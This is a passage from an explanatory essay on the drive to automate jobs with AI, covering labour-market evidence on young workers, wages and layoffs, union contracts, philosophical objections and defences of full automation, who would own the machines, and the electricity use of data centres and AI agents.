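Erik Brynjolfsson, an economist at Stanford, argued in *The Turing Trap* (2022) that AI research focuses too much on imitating humans. The title refers to Alan Turing's test, which a machine passes if people can't tell it from a human. Researchers with that aim tend to build substitutes for people. As the substitutes improve, workers lose bargaining power and then political influence. Brynjolfsson calls this a trap because it leaves workers less able to demand anything different. He also imagines an inventor automating every job in ancient Greece. The Greeks would have had plenty of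 pottery and woven cloth without working for it, but no vaccines or telephones. Most of the rise in living standards since then has come from people doing things that nobody could do before.

Brynjolfsson blames incentives for the focus on replacing workers. Matching a human gives researchers a clear target. Managers can replace a worker with a machine more easily than they can redesign the work around both. Governments further encourage replacement by taxing wages more heavily than income from machines.

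In *Power and Progress* (2023), the MIT economists Daron Acemoglu and Simon Johnson argue more broadly that people with power and a persuasive vision choose the direction of technology, and that nothing guarantees workers a share of the gains. Acemoglu has also written about "so-so" automation, such as self-checkouts and automated phone menus. When automation takes over workers' tasks and lowers costs a great deal, firms can sell more and hire people for other tasks. So-so automation takes over tasks but saves too little to lead to that hiring. Mediocre AI can therefore be worse for workers than excellent AI that replaces the same number of them, though excellent AI would probably replace more.

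OpenAI's charter and Mechanize's simulated workplaces fit this account fairly well, since the goal of both is AI that does jobs by itself. But nobody seems to have measured how much research money has been diverted from augmentation to replacement, and the same model can be used for either. This is the hardest to test of the three ways the goal might affect workers before it is reached.

### Young workers and everyone else

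US labour market data show little sign of AI's effects overall. Unemployment was 4.1% in October 2026. The Yale Budget Lab, an economic policy research centre, has tracked the mix of occupations since ChatGPT came out in November 2022. Its researchers wrote in an article for Brookings that if AI were automating jobs on a large scale, the share of people working in the most exposed occupations should fall. Their first report, covering 33 months, found that the mix of occupations was mostly stable. Their October 2026 update found no connection between AI use and employment or unemployment, according to EconoTimes' *Economists Test AI as Effects on Research Jobs Remain Unclear* (2026).

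The strongest evidence of an effect concerns people at the start of their careers. In *Canaries in the Coal Mine?*, Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026) use records from the payroll company ADP to follow a fixed set of firms, with between 3.5 and 5 million employees, from January 2021 to June 2026. They sort occupations into five groups by how much of the work a language model could do or speed up. Between November 2022 and June 2026, employment of workers aged 22 to 25 fell by about 11% in the two most exposed groups and grew by about 10% in the other three. Young workers' employment in the two most exposed groups was therefore 19% lower than if it had grown as fast as in the other three. Older workers showed no comparable gap.

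The gap comes from employers hiring fewer young workers into exposed jobs. Those already in such jobs didn't leave or lose them more often than before. This is what a hiring freeze would look like, although employers could just as well freeze hiring because AI was already doing the work.

Brynjolfsson and colleagues say they have not shown that AI caused the gap, and their own checks give reasons for doubt. Exposed occupations tend to require a degree, and when the researchers adjust for that, the difference between the most and least exposed groups falls from 18% to 9%. Exposed occupations also boomed early in the pandemic, and the researchers attribute 13 percentage points of the fall of about 30 since mid-2020 to the end of that boom. For 2022 to 2024, their payroll sample shows a gap of 13%, while the American Community Survey, a large government survey, shows only about 2%.

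*The Early Impacts of AI on Employment among Recent College Graduates* (Fairlie and Wu, 2026) looked for an effect in the summer of 2026, when a new class of graduates was entering the job market and more workplaces than ever were using AI. It found no significant rise in recent graduates' unemployment compared with earlier summers, older graduates or young people without degrees, even after counting people who wanted a job but weren't looking for one. This doesn't rule out the Stanford finding, since graduates who can't get jobs exposed to AI may take other kinds of work.

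The Stanford gap grew from 15% in July 2025 to 19% in June 2026, or about 0.4 percentage points a month. That is slightly slower than its average of nearly 0.5 since ChatGPT came out, even though METR's time horizon, at its recent pace, would have doubled about three times in those 11 months. If employers adjusted their hiring closely to what the latest models could do, the gap would probably have grown faster than before, although employment may take time to respond.

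There is better evidence that the type of use matters. Anthropic publishes figures on whether people use its model Claude to do a task for them or to work through it with them. Using these figures, Brynjolfsson and colleagues found that young workers' employment fell in occupations where people mostly used Claude to automate tasks, but not in those where people mostly worked alongside it. In the second group, employment of workers over 40 rose slightly. This supports the central distinction in *The Turing Trap*, but it counts against the claim that researchers determine the outcome, because people in both groups used the same model.

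### The Danish evidence

Researchers in Denmark can make a check that US payroll data don't allow, because they can see which workplaces use AI. For *Still Waters, Rapid Currents*, Humlum and Vestergaard (2026) surveyed 25,000 workers at 7,000 workplaces in 11 occupations exposed to AI, including accountants, journalists and software developers, and linked their answers to government records of pay and hours. They compared chatbot users with similar non-users, before and after chatbots arrived.

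They found no effect on earnings or hours, and ruled out an average effect of more than 2%. Most users who saved time said they spent it on other tasks, as one would expect from augmentation. Early-career employment in exposed occupations also fell in Denmark, but workplaces that encouraged staff to use chatbots did not cut jobs or hire any differently from those that didn't.

The Danish records stop in December 2024, when the leading models could complete only tasks that took a skilled person less than an hour, so they provide little evidence about the agents of 2026. They do show that something other than the use of AI was reducing jobs for young people in Denmark at the time. The cause might have been unrelated to AI, or employers might have hired less because of what they expected AI to do, even if they hadn't adopted it. Comparing employers that use AI with employers that don't would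 miss that effect.

### Pay and productivity

The evidence on pay is mixed. *The Impact of AI on the U.S. Labor Market* (Edlich and Slok, 2026) compared 321 occupations from 2015 to 2025. It found a 6.7% decline in real wage growth after 2023 in the occupations where people used Claude most, but no detectable effect on employment. The decline was 10.7% for the lowest-paid quarter of workers, while top earners saw no significant change. Edlich and Slok, who work for the investment firm Apollo, estimate the loss at $28 billion a year for 5.8 million workers, or about $4,800 each. They conclude that employers are keeping the gains from AI by holding down pay.

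That is what the bargaining example predicts. But low-paid Americans had unusually large pay rises just after the pandemic, so some of the slowdown may have other causes. Brynjolfsson and colleagues also found little difference in base pay between more and less exposed jobs. Among people who stayed with the same firm, pay grew more slowly in the more exposed jobs, but the difference was small and not specific to the young. Their data leave out bonuses and shares, which make up much of the pay in some exposed professions. The Danish result is weaker evidence against a bargaining threat than it looks, because a threat to a whole occupation would lower pay for everyone in it, whether or not they use chatbots.

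If AI were already replacing workers on a large scale, output per hour should be rising unusually fast, since fewer people would be producing the same amount. Executives had seen little of this by January 2026. In the survey by Yotzov and colleagues, 89% said AI had had no effect on sales per employee at their firm over the previous three years. On average, they expected it to raise productivity by 1.4% over the next three years, and by 2.25% in the United States. If the threat of replacement were instead weakening workers' bargaining power across the economy, productivity would grow at its usual pace while workers' share of national income fell. Even that pattern wouldn't prove the threat was the cause, because economists were arguing about a decline in workers' share long before ChatGPT.

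### Replacement, anticipation or excuse

Employers increasingly name AI as the reason for layoffs. Challenger, Gray & Christmas, a firm that companies hire to help dismissed staff find new jobs, counts the job cuts that US employers announce and the reasons they give. Employers attributed 142,393 cuts to AI in the first 11 months of 2026, or 21% of the total, according to CFi.CN's *11月AI裁员暴增16倍 非科技企业重组潮来临* (2026), a Chinese summary of the firm's figures. Stout put the share for 2025 at 4.5%. Yet Blumenfeld's *Challenger Report* (2026) shows that employers announced 41% fewer cuts overall than in the same months of 2025. More than half of that fall came from government, which had made huge cuts the year before.

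Human Resources Director's *AI blamed for 112,713 job cuts* (2026) points out that the count records the reasons employers give, which may not be what caused each cut. An executive who hired too many people in 2022, or whose sales are falling, has an obvious reason to tell investors that the job cuts are part of modernising the company. Many of the cuts are also still only planned. In November 2026 Procter & Gamble said it would use automation to reduce its product-supply workforce by 20% to 30% by 2030. It may already have some of that automation working and only be planning the rest.

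Payroll data don't show whether an employer cut a job because AI had taken over the work, because the employer expected AI to do so later, or because sales were weak. A researcher would have to look at what happened before and after the cut to find out.

| | AI already does the work | The employer expects AI to do it | AI is an excuse |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI use in the team before the cut | High | Low, or still on trial | Could be anything |
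| The firm before the cut | Could be healthy | Could be healthy | Falling sales or too many staff |
| Work done after the cut | About the same | Less, or the remaining staff work harder | Less, because there is less demand |
| Later hiring for those jobs | Little | Resumes if the forecast fails | Resumes if sales recover |

No public data set covers all of this. ADP's data include jobs and dates, but ADP removes the names of firms, so Brynjolfsson and colleagues can't match the data with records of which firms use AI. They compared states instead, and found that young workers' employment in the jobs most exposed to AI fell furthest where people used Claude most. This is consistent with AI actually replacing workers, but those states may also differ in other ways that affect employment. Researchers can survey executives about AI use and the reasons for job cuts, but executives may not answer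 candidly, or may not know.

AI companies have detailed records of how business customers use their models, and payroll companies know when those customers cut jobs. If both let independent researchers link their records, with privacy protections, the researchers could fill in most of the table for thousands of firms. Official forms could also help. Since 2025, New York State has asked employers who give notice of a mass layoff whether automation was a reason, and a company may answer a regulator more carefully than it writes a press release.

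Changes in the forecasts offer a rougher test. If employers cut jobs because they believe the forecasts, cuts should fall when forecasters back down, as Altman and Suleyman did in May and June 2026. The Challenger count did fall, from an average of about 16,000 AI-related cuts a month up to July to about 2,900 a month from August to October. It then jumped to 20,992 in November, when consumer-goods makers and insurers were among the companies citing AI as a reason. A few large announcements can produce swings like these, and other layoffs were also low in the autumn, so this is only weak evidence. But the count rose sixteenfold between October and November, and AI can't have improved that much in a month.

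### What union contracts did about the threat

The Writers Guild of America, which represents US film and television writers, went on strike for 148 days in 2023. AI was one of the main issues, although few people thought it could write a good screenplay. Studios pay less for rewriting a script than for writing one, and the writers feared that a studio could generate a bad draft with AI, hire a writer to "rewrite" it, and pay the lower fee for what amounted to a new script.

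The three-year contract that ended the strike ruled out this option. AI-generated text does not count as a writer's work or as source material, so a writer who starts from an AI draft gets the same pay and credit as one who starts from nothing. Studios must tell writers when they give them AI-generated material and can't require them to use AI. Under the contract, studios can still experiment with AI and make fewer programmes.

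In the bargaining example, the worker could restore the wage of 70 only by proving that the software didn't work. The writers' contract directly lowers the value of the studio's fallback. If a studio can't use an AI draft to pay a writer less, believing that the drafts will soon be good gives it little advantage in negotiations. The two sides didn't have to agree about what AI could do, and the protection against lower rewriting fees still applies when the models improve.

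Other unions have made replacement more expensive instead of restricting it. In Las Vegas, the Culinary Workers Union, which represents hotel and casino staff, won contracts in 2023 that give workers notice of new technology and severance pay of $2,000 for each year of service if it eliminates their job. An employer that replaces someone with ten years' service would therefore owe them $20,000, which makes it more expensive to dismiss people before knowing whether the technology can do their work.

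These contracts mostly protect people who already have jobs. The writers also won minimum staffing levels for many television series, which keep some places open for newcomers, but such terms are rare, and only about one American worker in ten belongs to a union. Young people who can't get hired have no employer to bargain with, and judging by the Stanford figures, they have suffered most of the damage so far, if AI is causing it.

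## Whether the goal is wrong in itself

Some critics think it is wrong to try to make human workers unnecessary, whatever comes of it. They would still object if economists found that AI had nothing to do with the shortage of jobs for young people.

Their arguments concern the companies' intentions, the power they would gain, the public's lack of a say, and the value of work. Most of these arguments depend partly on what would happen to the people replaced.

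### Intending job losses and foreseeing them

People often judge an act partly by its aim. Someone who poisons a colleague's coffee has done wrong even if the colleague never drinks it, and courts punish attempted murder. The best-known theory of this kind is the doctrine of double effect. Philosophers usually trace it to Thomas Aquinas's discussion of self-defence, according to *Defending the Doctrine of Double Effect*. *Scanlon on Intention and Permissibility* (Lillehammer, 2010) gives the traditional version, which permits an act with both good and bad effects if it meets four conditions. The act must be good or neutral in itself. The person must not intend the bad effect. The bad effect must not be what causes the good one. The good effect must be large enough to justify the bad one. A pilot may therefore bomb a munitions factory knowing that some civilians nearby will die, but may not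 kill the same number of civilians to frighten the enemy into surrender.

The doctrine of double effect concerns intended harm, and it isn't clear that Mechanize intends any, even though it wants full automation. By this standard it may be no worse than Anthropic, which warns about job losses. One test of intent is whether the plan would still work if the harm didn't happen. If every displaced worker received the same income from another source, Mechanize's customers would save just as much, because their savings come from no longer paying the worker and don't depend on the worker becoming poor. Intending that someone lose a source of income is also an ordinary part of business. A baker who opens a shop opposite another baker hopes to take the other's customers. Unless double effect condemns the baker too, the case against Mechanize depends on whether the benefits justify the losses, which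 is a question about effects.

The philosopher T. M. Scanlon rejects the doctrine altogether. According to McMahan's *Intention, Permissibility, Terrorism, and War* (2009), most moral philosophers agreed until about 1970 that intentions can affect whether an act is permissible. In *Moral Dimensions* (2008), Scanlon argues that they had confused whether a person may do something with how well the person reasoned in deciding to do it.

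Scanlon's hospital example, from Scanlon and Dancy's *Intention and Permissibility*, shows the difference. Five patients need organs, and a sixth will die without a drug that the hospital has. A doctor who withholds the drug to obtain the organs clearly acts wrongly. Scanlon says this is because the doctor has a duty to treat the patient, and other people's need for organs is no exception to it. The doctor's intention that the patient die shows what was wrong with the doctor's thinking, but it isn't what makes the act wrong. Similarly, a prime minister deciding whether to approve a bombing raid would ask about the target and the likely deaths. It would be absurd to say that the decision depended on what the commander would intend at the time.

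If Scanlon is right, two companies that sell the same system with the same results are equally right or wrong to do so, even if one wants the job losses and the other regrets them. Critics then lose the simplest objection based on companies' aims, but companies also lose the defence that they never wanted anyone out of work. This may help the critics overall, because they have much better evidence that the large companies foresee job losses than that they intend them.

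Scanlon accepts that intentions can matter indirectly, because they help to predict what someone will do next. If a company wants to replace accountants and its first product only helps them, it will keep working on the product. A company that merely foresees replacing them might stop working on it if customers were satisfied.

Intentions also matter when people cooperate because of what they believe those intentions are. In one of Scanlon's examples, you tell a friend your strategy for winning an election, not knowing that she plans to run for the same post. She wrongs you by letting you go on. An accountant who spends a month explaining her job to a software company, believing that it is building her an assistant, has the same complaint if the company plans to replace her, even if the software never works. But the wrong here is the deception, so the charge applies less to Mechanize, which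 announced its aim on its website, than to a company that talks only about helping people.

Lillehammer thinks Scanlon concedes too little. If I tell your friends about an embarrassing failure of yours just to humiliate you, my purpose seems enough to explain why I acted wrongly. An employer who automated a department to humiliate its staff might be doing something similar. But AI companies usually say they want profits, growth or new medicines, and wanting those things isn't contempt.

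### Power that nobody can check

A second argument starts from freedom. Philip Pettit, a political philosopher, holds that people are unfree to the extent that someone else can interfere in their choices at will, without having to answer for it. He calls this domination. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Republicanism* gives the standard example of a slave whose kindly master leaves him alone. If freedom meant only that nobody interfered, this slave would be fairly free, and he would become freer as he learned to please his master. Pettit thinks that is plainly wrong, and that the slave needs laws that take away the master's power.

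This idea appeals to critics of AI companies because it doesn't require anyone to have suffered yet. A company that controlled whether millions of people could earn a living would dominate them even if it treated them generously.

No AI company has that power now. *Does a Mugger Dominate?* (Gädeke 2020) quotes Pettit's condition that the capacity to interfere must be "more or less ready to be exercised". By that definition, a villain who has left his gun at home doesn't dominate the people he meets in the park, and a company trying to build AI that can do everyone's work is at most seeking the power to dominate. That may still be a good reason to stop it, as Gädeke allows, but the reason is only as strong as the company's chance of success.

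It also matters that the extra power would go to employers, not AI companies. OpenAI can't dismiss an accountant at another firm, but her employer can, and most American employers could already do so for almost any reason. The prospect of losing her work restrains them, but the bargaining threat of replacing her with AI weakens that restraint. Hamilton (2025) argues in *Digital Domination* that technology companies already dominate people through advertising and social-media algorithms, but that is power over what users see and think, not over their jobs.

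Competition raises another difficulty, because Pettit insists that only an agent can dominate, not a system or network. Jaarte tests this with capital flight, in which many investors, acting separately, can defeat a policy that most citizens want by moving their money abroad. No investor could do this alone, so on Pettit's definition nobody has been dominated. Likewise, if accountants lost their jobs to five competing AI companies, none of which could have saved the profession by holding back, the accountants would not count as dominated.

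Such cases fit better with Gädeke's account, in which domination rests on laws and customs that consistently give some people power and take it from others, and can be systemic, with no particular master. An economy in which owners kept all the income from the machines and displaced workers had no claim to it could count as domination of this kind. But then the critic is objecting to property and employment law as much as to the AI companies.

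The argument can even support replacement. In an interview with Persuasion, an online magazine, Pettit explained that for the Romans being free meant being free of a "boss". Most employees have one, and some of Pettit's followers support an unconditional basic income, a regular payment to everyone, because it would let people leave a bad employer without depending on charity or an official's judgment. Someone with a secure right to such an income would have fewer masters than most workers have today.

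### Whether the public has to agree

In November 2026 Axios reported that some people at Anthropic thought humanity should hand some decisions to superintelligent AI. Amodei called it absurd to suggest he believed this, and said his essays constantly stressed that AI must be governed by "legitimate democratic processes". Lovely (2026), in *Dario Amodei Has a Funny Conception of Democracy*, replied that nobody could democratically pursue replacing people with machines: "No one voted for this, nor would they if given the chance." Truthdig's *The Tyrannical Race to Build Superintelligence* makes the same complaint about the whole industry. The complaint rests on an old principle in democratic theory, that people affected by a public decision should have some say in it. *The Right to AI* (2025) applies this principle to AI.

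According to Bolt (2026), in *Should Voters Get a Say on AI?*, Amodei acknowledged on the television programme 60 Minutes that "no one" had elected him, but argued against letting voters decide AI's future. History offers some support for his view. Nobody voted on the tractor, the telephone or the computer. About 40% of American workers had farm jobs in 1900, and fewer than 2% do now. If farmworkers had been asked to approve that change, they might well have refused, because they knew what they would lose and nobody could yet name the jobs their grandchildren would do.

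This shows that consent has been rare, which doesn't prove that it was unnecessary. Tractor manufacturers weren't trying to do everyone's work, and people who left the farms could go to factories and offices. Governments have also made public decisions about some technologies. *The Compulsory Imaginary* (2026) contrasts AI with South Korea's nuclear programme, where the state set out the vision of the future and was formally accountable for it. AI companies' chief executives now set out the vision in their own essays, which present AGI as inevitable, and that would leave little point in asking permission.

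How much consent a technology needs presumably depends on how much it will change, which is why people don't demand a vote on a new spreadsheet. Lovely starts from how transformative Amodei expects AI to be, without having to prove that forecast. That is a fair way to argue with Amodei, but someone who rejects the forecast can't use the argument in the same way, so the argument depends on expected capability.

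It is also unclear what would count as agreement. Americans can't consent on behalf of call-centre workers in India, and there is no world referendum. Pettit's more practical standard requires that citizens have effective ways to contest decisions, but not that they approve each one beforehand. Under this standard, a company could build AI without asking, as long as legislatures could still stop it or change its course. The companies might fail even this test if they move faster than any legislature can.

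Polls suggest that Lovely is right about how Americans would vote. The Future of Life Institute's *New Poll* (2026) surveyed 1,004 likely US voters in February. They preferred human control to speed by eight to one, and 69% wanted a ban on superintelligence until someone had proved it safe. The institute campaigns for such a ban, and it asked people to choose between opposing statements, which is easier than weighing the drawbacks of a real law. Blue Rose Research surveyed about 2,000 Americans on the futures that AI developers hope for, and Teslo's *Building an unpopular world* (2026) reports that they did not find these futures attractive. Teslo also quotes Tao Lin, a safety researcher at Anthropic, who said "People should be angry at me and everyone else developing AI" and who expects nearly everyone to become permanently unemployable and live on welfare.

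### What people would lose with their jobs

A job gives people skills, social standing and a sense of purpose as well as an income. In *Will Life Be Worth Living in a World Without Work?*, Danaher (2017) treats who gets the gains from automation and what people would do with their lives as separate questions. A government could answer the first with money, but the second is harder and would remain even if everyone were rich.

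Skills may be the easiest of these to keep. People still play chess decades after computers began to beat them. Standing is harder to keep, because it depends partly on other people needing what you do, and they rarely need your hobby. *Republicanism at Work* concludes that workers want both freedom from a domineering boss and not to feel alienated from what they do.

Some religious thinkers go further and treat work as part of the purpose of human life. In the encyclical *Laudato si'* (2015), Pope Francis wrote that technological progress should not increasingly replace human work, because work is a path to growth and personal fulfilment. This is an objection to the goal itself, so neither a generous income nor a better AI model would answer it. But it does not directly apply to the AI companies' goal, because work is not the same as paid employment. Parents who no longer had to earn a living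 could still raise children, and volunteers could still look after a church, though they might do so knowing that a machine could do it better.

The economist Tyler Cowen doubts that people will run short of purpose. In the talk *Human life in a post-AGI world*, he predicts more leisure but not mass unemployment, and expects events to be so dramatic that people will be exhausted by "all the meaning" in their lives. He says AI has made him busier, though he doesn't have to work so hard. Someone whose job is dull and badly paid may not have the same experience.

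The widest agreement on the value of human work so far is *The Pro-Human AI Declaration* (2026), which came out of a two-day meeting in New Orleans organised by the Future of Life Institute. Its preamble condemns a "race to replace" people, first as creators, carers and companions and then in most jobs. The signatories include both Steve Bannon, Donald Trump's former strategist, and Susan Rice, Barack Obama's former national security adviser. Others include the broadcaster Glenn Beck, the consumer advocate Ralph Nader, the president of the National Association of Evangelicals, the economists Daron Acemoglu and David Autor, and the AI researcher Yoshua Bengio. The American Federation of Teachers, the actors' union SAG-AFTRA and the technology institute of the AFL-CIO, the main US union federation, signed as organisations.

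Bracy, who runs the left-leaning campaign group TechEquity, attended the meeting and describes it in *The Critics are Right*. Bracy had never met 97% of the people there, who included religious leaders and parents whose children had died after using chatbots. Bracy had come to think that progressives talk too much about corporate power and too little about what it means to be human. Bracy writes that whether AGI is close doesn't really matter politically, because AI is already changing society.

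The signatories agree on less than the preamble suggests. None of the declaration's 33 principles forbids companies to automate jobs. The closest principle is that decisions about AI's role in transforming work "require democratic support, not unilateral corporate or government decree". Another calls for sharing the prosperity that AI creates but doesn't specify how, so a union official and a conservative who wants lower taxes can both sign it. The declaration is good evidence that dislike of the goal crosses party lines, but much weaker evidence of agreement on an alternative.

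### The case for the goal

Many people have hoped that machines would replace human labour, the prospect these signatories fear. In 1930 the economist John Maynard Keynes predicted that within a century people in rich countries would be four to eight times better off and might work 15 hours a week. He thought unemployment caused by technology would be temporary, and that the lasting problem would be learning to use free time well. Wealth has grown roughly as he predicted, but people still work far more than 15 hours a week. Skidelsky (2019), in *Economic Possibilities for Ourselves*, adds that low unemployment figures now hide a large group of people in insecure work with too few hours.

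The socialist Paul Lafargue had already called for a three-hour day in *The Right to be Lazy*, which he wrote in prison in 1883. Dissident Voice's *The Relevance of Utopianism* describes it as the workers' most popular pamphlet of the century after *The Communist Manifesto*. Aaron Bastani revived the hope of less work in 2019 with *Fully Automated Luxury Communism*, in which machines do the work and everyone shares what they produce. But the historian Aaron Benanav, also on the left, argues that everyone could have a decent life if people shared out the necessary work, without waiting for machines to do it.

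The boldest claim is that losing jobs would itself be a benefit. Danaher (2019) argues in *Automation and Utopia* that work is bad for most people most of the time, in ways they don't always appreciate, and that society should hasten the end of work. On this view, the critics are wrong, and a company that could free people from their jobs would have to justify not doing so.

Danaher is much less keen on automating the rest of life. He warns that it could deprive people of achievements, make the world harder to understand, monopolise their attention, manipulate them, and turn them into passive recipients of whatever machines provide. His preferred answer is for people to pursue their projects in virtual worlds. But AI companies aren't building machines that work only in offices, and a system that could do every job could also do most of what people might take up instead.

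In *The future of AI is already written*, the founders of Mechanize make the most complete case that full automation is inevitable (Barnett, Besiroglu and Erdil, 2025). They note that inventors often make the same discovery independently, as Charles Hall and Paul Héroult did in 1886 with the process for smelting aluminium. They argue that societies can give up a technology with good substitutes, such as nuclear power, but not one that offers a large and unique advantage, such as nuclear weapons. They also argue that tools that help workers will lose to machines that replace them, because a person with a better vacuum cleaner can still clean only one room at a time, while a thousand robots can clean a thousand rooms.

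Even if all of this is true, the goal could still be wrong. Mechanize's founders accept that governments may be able to delay a technology, so the practical question is whether it should arrive sooner or later. They favour sooner, because automated research could produce cures that extend billions of lives. A critic can reply that a delay would give governments time to decide how people will live without wages. Both sides are then weighing the benefits and harms of a delay, which requires a view of what AI will be able to do.

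### Who would own the machines

In *Life after work* (2025), Mechanize's founders write that full automation would cause wages to collapse, perhaps below what a person needs to stay alive. Epoch AI's *AGI could drive wages below subsistence level* reaches a similar conclusion from diminishing returns. If AI adds a vast number of workers while land and other resources grow more slowly, each extra worker adds less output, and pay falls.

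People would live on investments, rents and government payments instead of wages. The founders calculate that if US output and tax revenue both rose tenfold, the government could pay every adult over $150,000 a year. They compare this change with the end of child labour. As machines made families richer, children stopped working and went to school, and few people regret it.

The comparison is imperfect because the children who stopped working had parents who loved them and still earned wages, while displaced adults would depend on strangers. The calculation also depends on tax revenue keeping pace with output. Most US federal revenue now comes from taxes on personal incomes and payrolls, which would shrink if wages collapsed, so Congress would have to tax the owners of AI far more heavily than it taxes owners of capital now. Barnett and colleagues admit that people who own almost nothing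 might "perhaps even starve", but consider the risk small for citizens of rich democracies, who are a minority of the world's population.

Some economists who take replacement seriously reach the same conclusion, with conditions. *Preparing for the (Non-Existent?) Future of Work* finds that if machines make labour less valuable, it would be best to phase out work gradually, starting with people who produce little and dislike their jobs. But a basic income, paid as a benefit or from widely shared ownership of capital, would then be needed to avoid "mass misery".

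On the left, too, support for automation depends on ownership. In Aftermath's *The Left Doesn't Hate Technology, We Hate Being Exploited*, Gita Jackson asks who benefits from any technology, and answers that AI mainly benefits the people making money from it. Jackson also thinks that language models can't reason, but the complaint about who benefits doesn't depend on that. Bastani and Mechanize could have the same machines in mind, but they disagree about who should own them and how everyone else should get paid.

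| Where people's income would come from | Who could be left out | Who could cut it off |
|---|---|---|
| Shares and property they already own | People who own little or nothing | Nobody directly, though values can fall |
| Benefits with conditions attached | People who fail the conditions; foreigners | Officials and legislators |
| An unconditional basic income | Foreigners | Legislators |
| Public ownership of AI | People in countries that own none | Whoever controls the state |
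| Voluntary payments from AI companies | Anyone the companies choose | The companies |

Every arrangement in the table except the first depends on somebody continuing to pay. In *AI & Jobs*, Leicht describes a pessimistic view that governments and owners treat people decently only because they need their work, and would have no reason to continue once they didn't. Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025), in *Gradual Disempowerment*, fear that people would lose political influence in much the same way. *By default capital will matter more than ever after AGI* argues that talented people without money have bargaining power now because talent is hard to buy, and would lose it if owners could buy as much AI talent as they liked.

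Barnett and colleagues reply that the rich have never managed to stop redistribution. Rich countries now spend between 15% and 35% of their output on social programmes, up from single digits in the early 20th century, and much of that goes to people who don't work. But nearly all of this happened in countries that needed most adults to work and pay taxes. Their best example of a country that doesn't is Qatar, where migrants make up about 94% of the workforce and citizens can retire at 50 on a pension of at least $5,700 a month. Qatar shows that a state can look after people whose labour it hardly needs, but its citizens can't vote out the hereditary emir who rules them, so in Pettit's terms they have a kindly master.

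## Data centres: electricity, water, emissions and the towns that host them

The AI systems that would do people's jobs run in data centres, large buildings full of computers. These buildings burden people who may never use AI or lose work to it. Critics often treat these burdens as the strongest part of their case because meters can measure most of them.

### What a data centre takes in and gives off

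A data centre turns nearly all the electricity it uses into heat, and AI chips do this in very little space. By 2027 a single rack of servers, about the size of a large refrigerator, could draw as much power at its peak as 65 households, according to *The AI and energy nexus continues to evolve rapidly* by the International Energy Agency (IEA), which advises governments on energy.

Data centres have to remove the heat their chips produce, or the chips fail. Many do this by evaporating water, often from the town's drinking supply. Others circulate chilled liquid through closed pipes, which uses less water but usually more electricity.

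Data centres can harm people both nearby and far away. Neighbours may pay for new power lines through their electricity bills, and they hear the fans and generators. Carbon dioxide from a distant power station affects everyone a little, but if a data centre burns its own gas, its neighbours breathe the exhaust first.

### How much electricity data centres use

The IEA estimates that data centres used 485 terawatt-hours (TWh) of electricity worldwide in 2025. One TWh powers about 95,000 American homes for a year. *TokWatt* (Bahi, 2026), a database of published energy estimates, lists totals from the research firm Gartner and the US government's Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory.

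| Source | Area | Recent use | Forecast |
|---|---|---|---|
| IEA | World | 485 TWh in 2025 | About 950 TWh in 2030 |
| Gartner | World | 447 TWh in 2025 | 565 TWh in 2026; over 1,200 TWh in 2030 |
| Lawrence Berkeley | United States | 176 TWh in 2023 | 325 to 580 TWh in 2028 |

These bodies' estimates for a year that has already ended differ by 8%, so the forecasts shouldn't be treated as precise. The top of the Berkeley range is nearly twice the bottom. Lists of planned projects are an even worse guide. The IET's *IEA warns AI data centre electricity use will triple by 2030* reports that 140 proposed data centres in Britain could need 50 gigawatts (GW) between them, 5 GW more than the country's peak demand. Most presumably won't open. The IEA finds that shortages of chips, turbines and grid connections make the more extreme forecasts for 2030 less likely, though it thinks demand could be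 higher than expected after that.

The IEA projects that data centres will use around 3% of the world's electricity in 2030. That is modest for an industry that hopes to change the whole economy, but the load is concentrated in a few places and growing fast. Data centres used 17% more electricity in 2025 than in 2024, and those built for AI used 50% more.

### A year of chatbot prompts

A single question to a chatbot uses very little energy, as people who defend AI often point out. *Measuring the environmental impact of delivering AI at Google Scale* (Elsworth, Huang and colleagues, 2025) reports that the median text prompt to Google's Gemini assistant in May 2025 used 0.24 watt-hours (Wh), less energy than nine seconds of television. The measurement covers the AI chips, the computers around them, idle machines kept ready for busy periods, and cooling.

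Google's paper doesn't give the number of prompts, but OpenAI has published one for ChatGPT. It was 2.5 billion messages a day in mid-2025, according to UNU's *What over 2.5 Billion Daily Messages Reveal About ChatGPT Use*. Superlines' *Essential ChatGPT Statistics for 2026* describes this as still the latest official count, although ChatGPT passed a billion weekly users in August 2026. Multiplying the two gives a rough idea of what plain chat adds up to:

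- 0.24 Wh × 2.5 billion messages = 600 megawatt-hours a day
- 600 megawatt-hours ÷ 24 hours = 25 megawatts (MW) of continuous power
- 25 MW × 8,760 hours = 0.22 TWh a year

A one-gigawatt site running all year uses 8.76 TWh, so about nine days of its electricity would cover a year of these messages. Using Sam Altman's figure of 0.34 Wh for an average ChatGPT query would raise the power needed from 25 MW to 35 MW. If people now send three times as many messages, chat would still need less than a tenth of the site's power at Google's figure.

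The 0.24 Wh figure is a median, but calculating total electricity use requires an average, which partly explains why companies are building many sites of this size. If one message in a hundred started a long task that used 150 Wh, the median would hardly change, but the average would rise to about 1.7 Wh and the continuous power needed would rise from 25 MW to about 180 MW. A company can therefore publish an accurate median even when a small share of tasks uses most of its electricity.

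### Why long tasks and training change the picture

Bahi estimates that one task delegated to a coding agent uses 150 Wh, about 440 times the energy of a short chat answer, with a plausible range of 60 to 290 Wh. The estimate could be well off, because it comes from a single analyst's usage logs and no AI company has published measurements of its agents' energy use.

It is clearer why agents use so much energy than how much they use. An agent works in many small steps, such as opening a file or running a test, and at each step the model processes everything so far again. *The SIMPLE Law for Energy Cost of LLM Inference* (2026) reports a median of about 1,000 tokens (short pieces of text) or fewer for ordinary chat prompts, and 68,000 for agent requests to GitHub Copilot, a coding assistant.

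Companies avoid much of the repeated work by storing the model's intermediate results, a method called caching. About 63,000 of the 68,000 tokens are already in the cache. By one estimate that Bahi lists, reading a million tokens takes 390 Wh if they are new and 39 Wh if they are cached, and writing a million takes 1,950 Wh. The median request, which produces 247 tokens, would therefore use about 5 Wh:

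- 63,000 cached tokens: 2.5 Wh
- 5,000 new tokens: 2 Wh
- 247 written tokens: 0.5 Wh

Thirty such requests would use about 150 Wh. Without the cache, each request would use about 27 Wh instead of 5. Even with the cache, half of the energy goes to re-reading, which increases as the work goes on. *Re-Reading Is Not Free* (2026) found that the text an agent carries from one request to the next grows about fivefold over a session.

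None of these figures include training. A one-gigawatt site that spent three months training a new model would use about 2.2 TWh, ten times as much as the year of ChatGPT messages.

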